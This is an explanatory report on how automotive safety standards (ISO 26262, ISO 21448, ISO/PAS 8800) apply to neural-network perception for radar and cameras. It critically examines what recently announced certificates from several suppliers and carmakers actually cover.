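# Safety certification of machine-learning perception for radar and other automotive sensors: the claims and the evidence

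## How car safety standards treat a sensor that misses something

Cars carry radar, cameras and, in some cases, lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns their signals into a description of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the car, with a position and usually a speed for each. Automatic emergency braking and automated driving systems act on that description. Increasingly, perception software contains a trained model, a neural network that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

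Suppliers and researchers claim that experts can assess machine-learning perception software under the car industry's existing safety standards. The claim can rest on different findings: that a company runs a sound development process, that a piece of code complies with a standard, that a detector finds a certain share of the objects in a test, or that the risk on the road is acceptable. A company can establish that its process is sound and its code complies without measuring how many objects the detector finds. Even a good detection rate does not show that the risk is acceptable, because the harm from a miss depends on where and when it happens.

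A car might be travelling through a town at 50 km/h, using a neural network to turn data from its forward radar into a list of objects, when a woman steps off the kerb beside a parked lorry. The network reports the lorry but not the woman, and the car does not brake. Engineers call this a missed detection, or a false negative. It can happen even when the radar and processor are working normally and the code does what its programmers intended. For a long time, the industry's main safety standard covered only malfunctions, so it did not address this kind of error.

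### From chirps to a list of objects

An automotive radar sends out a rapid series of chirps, which are short radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the echo with the outgoing signal to get the difference between their frequencies, which is proportional to the echo's delay and so to the object's distance. *Near-Range Environmental Perception for Inland Waterway Vessels* (2024), a comparison of lidar and car radar on ships, describes this step. If the chirp's frequency rises at a rate S, an object at distance R produces a difference frequency of 2RS/c, where c is the speed of light. For example, if the chirp rises by 10 MHz every microsecond, the echo from a woman 30 metres away appears at 2 MHz.

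The radar measures an object's speed from the change in its echo's phase between one chirp and the next. Moving even a fraction of a millimetre between chirps shifts the phase, by 4πvT/λ for a closing speed v, a chirp interval T and a wavelength λ. At the usual 77 GHz the wavelength is about 3.9 mm, so a closing speed of 1.5 metres per second and an interval of 50 microseconds give a shift of about 14 degrees per chirp. The radar measures only the part of the speed that lies along its line of sight. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) describes how the radar measures angle with a row of receiving antennas. An echo from one side reaches the antennas at slightly different times, so its phase changes steadily along the row.

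Fourier transforms carry out these three measurements for the whole scene at once. Roldan, Palffy and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset*, call the result a radar cube. It is a grid with one cell for each combination of range, speed and direction, and each cell holds the reflected power. Most cells contain only noise, so the next step is to decide which ones contain an object.

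The classical way to pick out echoes from the background is a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector. It moves a window across the map of range against speed, as in *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026), and tests one cell at a time. It estimates the background from the surrounding cells and marks the cell if its power exceeds that estimate by a set margin. The estimate leaves out the closest neighbours because they may hold part of the same echo. The marked cells become a point cloud, in which every point has a position, a speed and a strength. Software then groups the points into objects, classifies them as, for example, "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and tracks them over time.

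The detector's window is set for a fixed object size. Roldan and colleagues point out that this suits road traffic badly, since a pedestrian and a lorry differ greatly in size and the same lorry covers fewer cells as it gets further away. A strong echo can also mask a weak one nearby. If a lorry's reflections fall in cells the detector treats as background, the threshold rises and a nearby pedestrian's echo may stay under it.

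A neural network can be used at several points in the radar processing chain. Roldan and colleagues replaced the threshold detector with a network trained on radar data, using the point cloud from a lidar on the same car as the target. They measured error as the average distance between the points of one cloud and the nearest points of the other. The network's error against the lidar was 77% smaller than that of the classical detectors. Because this measure averages over whole scenes, a cloud can score well even if a pedestrian is missing from it. Engert and colleagues kept the classical detector and used a network after it to draw boxes around vehicles from the detected points. In this design, an echo discarded by the threshold never reaches the network, so better training would not recover a pedestrian missed at that stage.

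### ISO 26262: hazards from malfunctions

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, addresses unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It covers two kinds of fault. A random hardware fault occurs when a chip or wire fails unpredictably in one car. A systematic fault is a mistake in design or programming that is present in every car of the series.

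Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the malfunctions a vehicle function could have, combine each with driving situations in which it could do harm, and rate every combination on three scales, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) summarises as follows:

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries.
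- Exposure runs from E0 to E4, from situations that almost never occur to those that occur very frequently.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and expresses whether an average driver in a fit state can still avoid the harm. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) glosses C3 as difficult or impossible to control.

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The standard sets out the levels in a table, and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the highest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL, and ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that fires without cause at level D, the failure of brake lights at level B and the failure of both rear lights at level A.

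For each hazard, the engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car shall brake for a pedestrian in its path", and derive from it requirements for the system, the hardware and the software. These requirements inherit the goal's ASIL, which determines the design, review and test methods the developers should use and what they must document. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) state the underlying principle in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, which is that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk of software failure to an acceptable level. They add that the approach does not centre on measuring error rates. Developing a detector to ASIL D therefore does not set a specific limit on how many pedestrians per thousand it may miss.

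Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, so Part 9 of the standard allows an alternative called ASIL decomposition. Engineers may meet one ASIL D requirement with two redundant elements, which can have lower levels, such as a radar channel and a camera channel that can each trigger the brakes. The permitted pairs for D are B with B, C with A, and D with QM. Each element's label keeps the original level in brackets, so two channels developed to B for a D goal are both labelled B(D). A component marked ASIL B(D) has been developed to level B and can serve as one half of such a pair, but it does not meet ASIL D on its own.

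The pair counts only if the two channels are sufficiently independent, and the developers still have to integrate them at the original level. Independence excludes common-cause failures, in which one condition defeats both channels at once. The standard example is the failure of a shared power supply. For perception, the harder cases are conditions in which both channels work properly but neither detects the woman.

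### Rating the missed pedestrian

Suppose first that the car drives itself and nobody is watching the road. A collision at 50 km/h can kill a pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Cars spend much of their time in towns, so the exposure is E4. With no driver to step in, controllability is C3. The sum is 10, so the safety goal receives ASIL D.

Two of these three ratings leave room for argument. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis by language models, includes a rule of thumb that starts urban roads at E4 and lowers the exposure class under certain conditions. It assigns severity S3 to any scenario with a pedestrian or cyclist. The rule did worse on exposure than all 18 language-model set-ups in the benchmark, so it is a rough guide at best. An analyst who describes the situation as "a pedestrian steps out close in front of the car" instead of "driving in town" will reach a lower exposure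 class. With E3 the sum is 9 and the level falls to C, even though the car and the woman are the same.

Controllability depends on the driver. If the braking function only assists someone who is watching the road, that person can still brake when the radar misses the pedestrian. A C2 rating then gives ASIL C, and C1 gives ASIL B. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) reports a hazard workshop in which the developers of SMIRK, an open-source research prototype for pedestrian emergency braking, used this argument. They concluded that the main hazard was braking for a pedestrian who is not there, because the driver can make up for a miss but can do little about sudden braking with another car close behind. Their later safety case, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), rates the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high and sets requirements against both errors. As cars take over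 more of the driving, drivers become less able to make up for a miss, and the ASIL rises.

A larger problem with the rating is that it applies only to malfunctions, and nothing malfunctioned in the example. The ASIL requires developers to guard against a failed receiver or a programming error that would have kept the car from braking. It does not cover a working radar and correct code that fail to detect the woman. In the introduction to its later standard, ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) states that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended function is safe and addresses faults that make a system deviate from it.

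ISO distinguishes a network's failure to detect a pedestrian from a systematic fault because the remedies differ. It concedes that the failure could also be read as a systematic fault, since the network deviates from what its makers intended. Salay and Czarnecki give a deeper reason for the distinction. The methods of ISO 26262 assume a complete specification against which engineers can check each step, but nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like to a sensor, which is why developers train networks on examples. Without a complete specification, engineers often cannot identify which requirement the network violated.

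### ISO 21448 and its four areas

ISO 21448, published in June 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers hazards that can arise even when no part has a fault. It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are limits of performance or specification that can lead to a hazard. A radar that cannot separate a person from a lorry at 30 metres has a performance insufficiency. The specification is insufficient if, for example, the requirements cover people on foot but omit wheelchair users.

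An insufficiency causes harm only in combination with a triggering condition, the specific circumstance that exposes it, which here is the lorry at the kerb. Whether the radar's miss then becomes a hazard depends on the rest of the car. If the radar alone decides when to brake, ISO calls this a single-point functional insufficiency. If a camera can also trigger the brakes, the car hits the woman only when both sensors miss her, and the insufficiency is called multiple-point.

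The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) number the resulting areas as known safe (1), known unsafe (2), unknown unsafe (3) and unknown safe (4). The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3.

If nobody has tried the scenario with the woman beside the lorry by the time the car goes on sale, that scenario is in area 3. It moves to area 2 when a test driver encounters it or an engineer thinks of it. The developers can then collect more training data, add a sensor, limit the function to lower speeds near parked vehicles, or switch it off in town. Once they have shown that the car copes, the scenario moves to area 1. The classification applies to the whole scenario, so the same gap in the object list would have been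 harmless if the woman had stayed on the pavement.

The standing objection to certified perception applies to area 3, because developers can work through a list of the scenarios in area 2 but can only estimate how many remain in area 3. The 2022 standard devotes a separate clause to unknown scenarios, and the usual evidence is a long run of driving or simulation without hazardous behaviour. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French industrial and research engineers, quotes the 2019 version's aim of reducing such situations "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". It also describes that version's example for emergency braking, in which developers take the rate of rear-end collisions without the function from field data, require the hazardous event to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres of data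 they need to show it.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that analysts under ISO 21448 use the severity, exposure and controllability classes of ISO 26262 to set an acceptance criterion, which expresses when the remaining risk is reasonable. They can then divide this criterion by how often a situation arises to find how often the car may fail in it. Suppose, as an illustration, that a car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 1,000 km, and that the criterion allows one failure to brake in 10 million km. The car may then fail to brake in at most one encounter in 10,000. An ASIL, the integrity level assigned under ISO 26262, does not supply this kind of performance requirement.

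### What falls under which document

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds a safety life cycle for the AI parts of a vehicle, with requirements on their data, testing, safety analysis and supervision in use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) places the AI system and its trained model under ISO/PAS 8800. It keeps the complete vehicle function and all conventional parts, including pre-processing such as the radar's Fourier transforms, under ISO 26262, and adds ISO 21448 wherever the function relies on complex sensors such as radar.

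The same collision can therefore fall to different documents, depending on its cause:

| Why the car does not brake for the woman | Where the cause belongs |
|---|---|
| A receiver in the radar has failed | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error deletes her points from the cloud | ISO 26262 |
| Everything works, but the network does not pick out a person beside a lorry | ISO 21448 for the braking function, ISO/PAS 8800 for the network |
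| The driver is using a motorway function in a town centre | ISO 21448, as foreseeable misuse, together with ISO 26262 |
| An attacker has tampered with the radar's software | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |

PAS stands for publicly available specification, a form ISO uses to publish guidance quickly before a full standard exists. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision on 14 October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 February 2026.

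### Assessment, certification and government approval

No law requires a radar supplier to obtain a certificate under any of these documents merely because the part will go into a car. Delseny and colleagues write that car equipment is not certified as such. A new vehicle model must meet national and international rules, but companies adopt the industrial standards voluntarily, partly for the commercial advantage. Railway equipment and its safety case, by contrast, must undergo an independent assessment before the application for approval.

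In an assessment, someone who did not produce the evidence examines it. ISO 26262 requires one at the higher safety integrity levels (ASILs). For ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the department that did the work, in management, resources and authority to release the product, but may work for the same company. The assessor's judgement often comes with conditions.

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A private body, such as one of the German TÜV companies, can assess a product or process under contract and certify it. A certificate's value depends on what it covers, which may be a company's development process, a software library, a chip or a complete sensor. Many certified components are "safety elements out of context", meaning that the supplier develops them against assumed requirements before it knows which car they will go into. The car maker must then check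 that the assumptions hold in its own vehicle. For example, a certificate for a radar module may rest on the assumption that a second sensor also watches for pedestrians.

In the European Union and many other countries, a government authority must grant type approval before a maker can sell a vehicle type. The authority bases its decision on tests and documents that regulations require. For emergency braking, these include track tests with a pedestrian dummy. TÜV companies often run such tests as technical services for the authority, so the same name can appear on a private certificate and on a type-approval report.

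The United States does not approve vehicles before they are sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test cars already on sale and force a recall. This self-certification is a legal declaration about the vehicle, backed by penalties. No regulator is involved when a supplier declares its own software compliant with ISO 26262.

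The car in the example could pass each of these routes. Its maker might have a certified process and a certified radar chip, and the car's braking system might have stopped for the dummy in a track test that had no lorry next to the dummy.

### The safety case

A safety case uses such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In the ISO 26262 version, as Salay and Czarnecki describe it, developers show that they followed each step of the safety life cycle with adequate rigour. They list the hazards and the safety goals that address them, trace each goal through the requirements to the software, and present the results of verification and testing. They must also argue that the lists of hazards and requirements are adequately complete.

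For perception a trace through the process is not enough, and the contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 reflects this: ISO gives assurance arguments a clause of their own, with headings for context, for categories of evidence and for the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Applied to the braking function, a safety case would need at least:

- the use it covers, including the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which the function has to work
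- the hazards, with both the missed pedestrian and the needless emergency stop among them, and the safety goals and acceptance criteria that follow
- a requirement on the network that someone can test, such as a maximum share of missed pedestrians at a stated distance
- test results, with an argument that the test data resemble the streets where the car will drive
- reasons for believing that the search for triggering conditions was thorough
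- the assumptions that others must meet, such as a working camera or an attentive driver
- a plan for watching the function in use.

The argument about triggering conditions is the hardest to support because it concerns scenarios that nobody has listed. A reader can check a test result by repeating the test, but to judge whether the developers should have thought of a parked lorry, the reader needs to know how they searched, for how long and on which roads. If the safety case leaves this out, the reader can't tell whether area 3 is empty or unexplored. The developers must also keep the argument up to date after the cars are sold. If they learn of a near miss beside a lorry, they must add the condition to the case, test for it and decide whether the claim of acceptable safety still holds.

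## What the certificates issued so far cover

Certificates under the car safety standards can cover products, processes or people, and SGS, a Swiss testing and inspection group, offers each kind separately (*Introducing ISO/PAS 8800*, 2025). Certificates for people are easy to recognise. For example, DEKRA, a German testing company, has issued some to specialists at a Chinese joint venture of Bosch who took its course on ISO/PAS 8800. Product and process certificates are easier to confuse, because a company can call itself "certified" whether the certifier assessed its product or audited its development process.

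### StradVision and Helm.ai under ISO 26262

StradVision, a South Korean company, makes SVNet, a program that uses a neural network to recognise objects in camera images. In February 2022 StradVision (2022) announced that the certifier TÜV Rheinland had granted it ISO 26262 certification for functional safety management. This covers how the company organises its engineering, such as who is responsible for safety, who reviews requirements and how the company controls changes. Frank Juettner, head of TÜV Rheinland's Korean branch, credited StradVision with building a management system, but he also spoke of "ISO 26262 certification for the software", which could mislead readers into thinking TÜV Rheinland had examined SVNet itself.

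StradVision's release gives no ASIL, no detection rate and no description of a test. It mentions an industry award for SVNet and plans to put the software into more than 50 vehicle models from 13 manufacturers, which shows that carmakers want it. The certificate is for ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and it came four months before the full version of ISO 21448 and almost three years before ISO/PAS 8800. SVNet could run as written and still miss a pedestrian beside a lorry, even if StradVision followed every ISO 26262 procedure correctly.

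*Helm.ai Announces Level 3 Urban Perception System with ISO 26262 Components*, an undated release from a US software company, describes certification that comes closer to covering the perception software itself. The product, Helm.ai Vision, combines the images of several cameras into one map of the car's surroundings. UL Solutions, a US certifier, rated Helm.ai's engineering processes at Capability Level 2 of ASPICE, a scheme the car industry uses to grade how well suppliers manage software development. It also certified the company "to meet ISO 26262 ASIL-B(D) requirements for components of its perception system". Helm.ai delivers these components as safety elements out of context for "Level 2+" systems.

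UL Solutions certified Helm.ai for "components" that the release does not name, so a reader can't tell whether they include the trained network or only the conventional code around it. A component labeled B(D) still needs a second, independent element to meet an ASIL D requirement.

The certificate also covers only "Level 2+" systems, although Helm.ai's headline advertises a Level 3 system. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, and "Level 2+" is the industry's name for more capable systems of this kind. At Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over. An attentive driver at Level 2+ can still brake for the woman. A carmaker that used the same components at Level 3 would lose that safeguard and would have to rate the hazard again.

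Helm.ai also claims "high accuracy" and says it has already validated the product for mass production, but it gives no detection rate to support either statement.

### Assessing a part before the car exists

A supplier that wants to sell the same software to several carmakers has no single car to analyse for hazards, so it analyses an assumed car instead and develops the software as a safety element out of context (SEooC).

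A supplier developing a camera perception component in this way might assume a Level 2+ car with an attentive driver, a particular type of camera and a separate radar channel that can also trigger the brakes. It then writes the requirement that such a car would probably place on the component, for example that the software must report an error within 100 milliseconds if it passes on a corrupted or outdated object list. The supplier gives this requirement the level B(D) and develops, reviews and tests the component accordingly.

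The assessor examines whether the component meets the assumed requirement and whether the supplier worked with the rigour ASIL B requires. The assessor cannot judge whether the requirement suits a particular car, because nobody has chosen the car yet, so the supplier states its assumptions in a safety manual. The manual usually describes the permitted hardware and settings, the errors the software reports, how the rest of the car should respond and the tests the customer must run after installation. Helm.ai, for example, writes that carmakers can integrate its certified components "as outlined in the safety manual".

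The carmaker then has to:

- compare the assumed requirements with those from its own hazard analysis and, if they differ, change the car's design or ask the supplier to change the component
- provide everything that the manual presupposes, which for a B(D) component includes the second channel and evidence that the two are independent
- run the software on hardware that meets the required level
- make sure that the car reacts in time when the software reports an error
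- test the combination in the vehicle, with the cameras where it has mounted them
- analyse under ISO 21448 which limits of the perception software could cause a hazard on the roads where the car will drive.

Only the carmaker can do most of this work. The supplier of a camera component, for example, cannot rule out common-cause failures with a radar it has never seen.

The assessment's coverage of missed detections depends on which requirement the supplier assumed. The requirement in the example concerns corrupted and late data, so a network could miss one in ten pedestrians and still meet it. A supplier could instead assume a maximum share of missed pedestrians at a stated distance. The assessor would then have to examine detection results, and a carmaker could compare the figure with its own needs. Helm.ai did not specify in its release which kind of requirement UL Solutions checked.

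### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO wrote ISO/PAS 8800 partly to deal with such missed detections. The specification covers insufficient outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors, and the trained AI model is one of the elements it applies to. A company could therefore seek an assessment of a perception network under it. It deals mainly with machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

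ISO organises the work along a life cycle. For a radar network that has to find pedestrians, the main parts are:

- AI safety requirements. The developers define the inputs that the network must handle, the errors they need to limit, and the metrics and thresholds for judging them. One requirement might cap the share of pedestrians that the network misses beside parked vehicles.
- Data. Developers specify, design, build, check and maintain the datasets, and analyse how a gap in the data could affect safety. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, stress that each safety requirement needs a two-way link to the requirements on the data. From the cap on missed pedestrians, a reviewer should be able to find the recordings of people beside lorries, and from those recordings the cap.
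- Verification and validation. The developers test the model alone, then together with the software before and after it, and finally inside the larger vehicle system. ISO also deals with the choice between simulated and physical tests.
- Safety analysis. Engineers look for the causes of the errors that testing has exposed. They can use established methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the events that could have produced it. The outcome may be more data, a different network design or a new requirement.
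- Assurance argument. The developers explain why the evidence supports the safety claim, and someone evaluates that explanation. An annex contains an example of its structure.
- Operation. The company collects data from cars on the road, evaluates new risks and periodically re-examines the assurance argument. If it retrains the network, it must validate and approve it again before putting it back into cars.

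ISO adds a clause on confidence in the software frameworks and tools used for training, because an error in them can end up in the model. Every clause on an activity ends with a list of work products, the documents and results the activity should produce. Auditors can ask for these work products.

The specification sets no limit on missed pedestrians. ISO says in the introduction that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible because AI has so many uses in vehicles and the technology changes so quickly. ISO instead asks each project to make its own argument that the risk is acceptably low. The specification does not cover the vehicle's hazard analysis, so developers have to take the acceptable level of risk from work under the other two standards.

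Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm show how much a company must decide for itself. Their example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. An AI component determines whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car may offer the function where it cannot operate safely, leave its lane and hit another vehicle.

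Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives no ASIL under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still calls for an assessment of the remaining risk, because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. An AI component without an ASIL can therefore need safety analysis, and they recommend ISO/PAS 8800 for such cases.

The developers start from a general requirement that the car use different kinds of sensor to check its location, and derive measurable ones from it. The component must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy may vary by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. It must produce a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score falls below 0.80, the car must begin handing control back to the driver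 within 100 milliseconds. The developers estimate the remaining risk from tests and compare it with a target. The paper suggests a target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold to 0.85.

The paper presents these numbers as a proof of concept, and an assessor would have to examine them closely. At five results a second, the component produces 180,000 results in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong, while the other half of the same requirement allows one false classification. The two limits are consistent only if the developers count a long run of wrong results as a single error.

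Showing that the risk target is met requires further evidence. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours means one per 1,000 km. To stay within one undesired event per million kilometres, at most one in 1,000 false classifications may lead to such an event. Testing the component alone cannot show this, because that proportion depends on traffic, drivers and the rest of the car.

### Process certificates for MUNIK, Geely and Dongfeng

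Most certificates that companies have announced under ISO/PAS 8800 cover processes. On 30 April 2025 MUNIK (2025), a safety technology firm in Shanghai, announced a DEKRA certificate for an "Automotive AI Safety Development Process". MUNIK describes it in the headline as DEKRA's first certificate under the specification and in the text as the world's first.

The carmaker Geely followed with a certificate on 24 June. SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025), published in August, reports that SGS-TÜV Saar, a certifier in the SGS group, issued it for "AI safety process compliance". The certifier's auditors visited the project several times and then confirmed that Geely's "newly established safety process architecture" complied with the specification. SGS names no car model, sensor or neural network.

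MarkLines' *Geely becomes first global automaker to achieve ISO/PAS 8800 certification* described the certificate more broadly. It reported that the certificate covered Geely's "road vehicle safety and AI systems" and that Geely had received accreditation from DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body. Readers could easily conclude that German authorities had examined the AI in Geely's cars, but DAkkS accredits the organisations that test and certify, and does not normally assess carmakers. SGS itself called the certificate the first global recognition of AI safety processes in the car industry, although MUNIK had announced DEKRA's certificate almost two months before Geely's announcement.

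The most recent process certificate dates from 27 August 2026. TÜV Rheinland (2026) describes it as the first it has issued under ISO/PAS 8800 and says it covers "the management processes of the product development and research center" of Dongfeng, a state-owned Chinese car group. The press release mentions no product or test result.

In a functional safety audit under ISO 26262, the auditor checks whether a company carries out the processes it should, whereas in a functional safety assessment the assessor judges whether a particular system has achieved functional safety. A process audit under ISO/PAS 8800 is similar to the ISO 26262 audit. The auditor reads the written procedures, asks who is responsible for each step and checks sample records to see whether people follow them.

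In the case of the woman beside the lorry, an auditor could ask how the company chooses the streets where it records training data and what happens when a test driver reports a missed pedestrian. Good answers, supported by records, would be real evidence about the company. But the auditor would not normally run the network on test scenes and count the misses, so a well-documented process could still produce a weak network.

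Geely describes the process architecture that SGS certified as newly established, so few products can have gone through it from start to finish. The part of ISO/PAS 8800 that deals with cars in use takes the longest to test in practice, because a company has to sell cars before it can learn from their failures.

### Synopsys and its data-security circuit

In March 2026, Synopsys, a US company that sells designs for parts of computer chips, announced that SGS-TÜV Saar had certified a MACsec circuit. Suriyanarayanan (2026), in *World First*, a post on the company's website, calls this the first product certification under ISO/PAS 8800. MACsec is a security method for Ethernet, which carries data between sensors and computers in some cars. The circuit encrypts the data and checks on arrival that nobody has altered it.

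The circuit contains no neural network. Suriyanarayanan argues that it still matters for AI, because a car can react wrongly if sensor data arrive late or if an attacker changes them. She writes that the certificate demonstrates predictable timing, but she gives no timing figures. Synopsys supplies customers with an AI safety manual, a safety analysis, an assurance argument and the assessment report, so a chip maker that buys the design can check the certifier's reasoning. On a separate product page, Synopsys claims ASIL B under ISO 26262, and compliance with ASIL D for systematic faults.

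Certifying such a circuit reduces one risk, but not the risk of missed detections. If a radar network leaves the woman out of its object list, the circuit still delivers that list securely and on time. Suriyanarayanan nevertheless presents ISO/PAS 8800 as a shift from "how it was built" to "how it performs in real-world operation". That is hard to reconcile with ISO's introduction, which sets no detailed requirements for product behaviour, or with the process certificates that DEKRA, SGS-TÜV Saar and TÜV Rheinland have issued under the same specification.

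### Mobileye and the word "certifies"

Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, published a post on 6 May 2026 headlined "TÜV SÜD Certifies Mobileye's AV Safety Approach for SAE Level 4". A Level 4 car drives itself without a driver's help, within limits such as a defined area. In the text, Mobileye (2026) writes that TÜV SÜD "formally recommended" its safety management system in March for a System Conformity Audit Report. Such a report indicates that the system meets the requirements of Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which contains the European Union's rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

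The auditors spent a year reviewing Mobileye's processes, its policies and how it assigns responsibility for safety at several sites. A recommendation like this helps a company towards approval, but the authority decides whether to approve a vehicle type. Mobileye's post about the review contains no data on detection. The review covered the company's management, not its technical argument that independent sensor channels can check one another.

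Mobileye also says that the recognition reflects "production ready" self-driving systems, but an audit of a management system does not establish that a product is ready. A safety management system should make the company notice when a product is not ready, which is a good reason for the EU to require one, but the authority still has to examine the product.

### Looking for a certified radar network

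A search of announcements up to 7 October 2026 found no certificate that lists a trained perception model as the certified item, for radar or any other sensor. SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a German press release about the Synopsys certificate, suggests that some may exist. It states that companies had previously used ISO/PAS 8800 mostly for complete AI systems or AI models. SGS gives no example, and it may have meant assessments that did not end in a certificate. Companies need not publish their certificates, so a supplier may also have shown one privately to a carmaker.

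The closest match for radar is a project to certify chips. Köhnen (2022), in a report for the testing company TÜV SÜD Rail, describes a request by Texas Instruments to test and certify six radar chips up to ASIL B under ISO 26262, and to test whether the company's methods for avoiding design errors met ASIL D. The project covers the chips' hardware and software. Some of the chips only send and receive signals, while others include a processor on which a customer can run its own detection software. A carmaker could use this kind of evidence to argue that faults will rarely cause the radar to produce a wrong signal, which addresses the first line of the table of causes in the previous section. The evidence does not cover a network that a customer later trains on the signals.

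An announcement can also include a chip's integrity level alongside a neural network that does not have that level. Infineon (2022) reported that TERAKI, a Berlin software company, had chosen Infineon microcontrollers for new radar detection software based on machine learning. Infineon promised greater accuracy and said the software runs on "ASIL-D compliant" microcontrollers. That level means the microcontroller is suitable for calculations with the strictest safety requirements. It does not depend on how well the software detects objects.

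The hardware that runs neural networks can have its own certificate. Brook-Jones reported in June 2023, in *aiMotive’s aiWare4 Neural Processing Unit achieves ASIL B certification*, that the certifier TÜV Nord had granted ASIL B to a processor design by the Hungarian company aiMotive. aiMotive has also developed the accompanying software to comply with ASIL B. Flaherty explains in *First ASIL B certification for neural processor IP* that reaching ASIL D requires a chip maker to build the design into a chip, and then a supplier to build the chip into a module with software. He adds that ASIL B is the highest level for such a design, but this does not seem to be a general rule, because Synopsys claims ASIL D for the systematic side of its circuit.

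A certified processor gives a carmaker grounds to trust that the network's output is computed correctly from its trained parameters. If those parameters cause the network to classify a pedestrian beside a lorry as background, the processor will reproduce that error every time.

| Holder and date | Issuer | What the certificate or report covers | Kind of object | Detection results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
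| Texas Instruments, January 2022 | TÜV SÜD Rail | Six radar chips with their software, submitted for ASIL B | Hardware and chip software | None |
| StradVision, February 2022 | TÜV Rheinland | Functional safety management under ISO 26262 | Management system | None |
| aiMotive, June 2023 | TÜV Nord | Neural processor design, ASIL B | Hardware | None |
| Helm.ai, undated | UL Solutions | Unnamed perception components, ASIL B(D), for Level 2+ | Software component | None |
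| Helm.ai, undated | UL Solutions | Engineering processes, ASPICE Level 2 | Process | None |
| MUNIK, April 2025 | DEKRA | AI safety development process under ISO/PAS 8800 | Process | None known |
| Geely, June 2025 | SGS-TÜV Saar | AI safety process under ISO/PAS 8800 | Process | None |
| Synopsys, March 2026 | SGS-TÜV Saar | MACsec circuit design under ISO/PAS 8800 | Hardware | None; the circuit detects no objects |
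| Mobileye, March 2026 | TÜV SÜD | Recommendation on safety management under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Management system | None |
| Dongfeng, August 2026 | TÜV Rheinland | Management processes of its research centre under ISO/PAS 8800 | Process | None |

Only the Helm.ai components could include a trained perception model, and the company does not say whether they do.

### Why certifiers look at the process

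Certifiers have a serious argument for examining processes. TÜV Rheinland writes that assessing the software is not enough for AI, because the datasets, the training and the system's behaviour in use can also affect safety. An audit of the whole life cycle can reveal unsuitable training data before they lead to a bad network. TÜV Rheinland adds that structured evidence may help a manufacturer with type approval and product liability questions.

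TÜV Rheinland's service page *ISO/PAS 8800* gives a more basic reason. Nobody can verify an AI system completely, so the specification spreads its measures over every phase from development to monitoring on the road. This approach suits the problem of unknown scenarios, because test results cover the scenes the testers thought of, while an audit can examine how they searched for others. Process evidence also stays useful for longer. A test result loses value when the developers retrain the network, but a sound retraining procedure still applies to the next version.

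TÜV Rheinland describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a framework that defines no specific requirements and leaves a lot of room for interpretation, without enough established best practice to guide companies. Two certifiers could therefore accept different amounts of evidence for the same activity. Companies with equally good audits could also sell networks of very different quality, because the audits don't include a required detection rate. An auditor can confirm that a company has a method for finding unknown scenarios, applies it and acts on the results, but neither the company nor the auditor knows how many dangerous scenarios have been missed.

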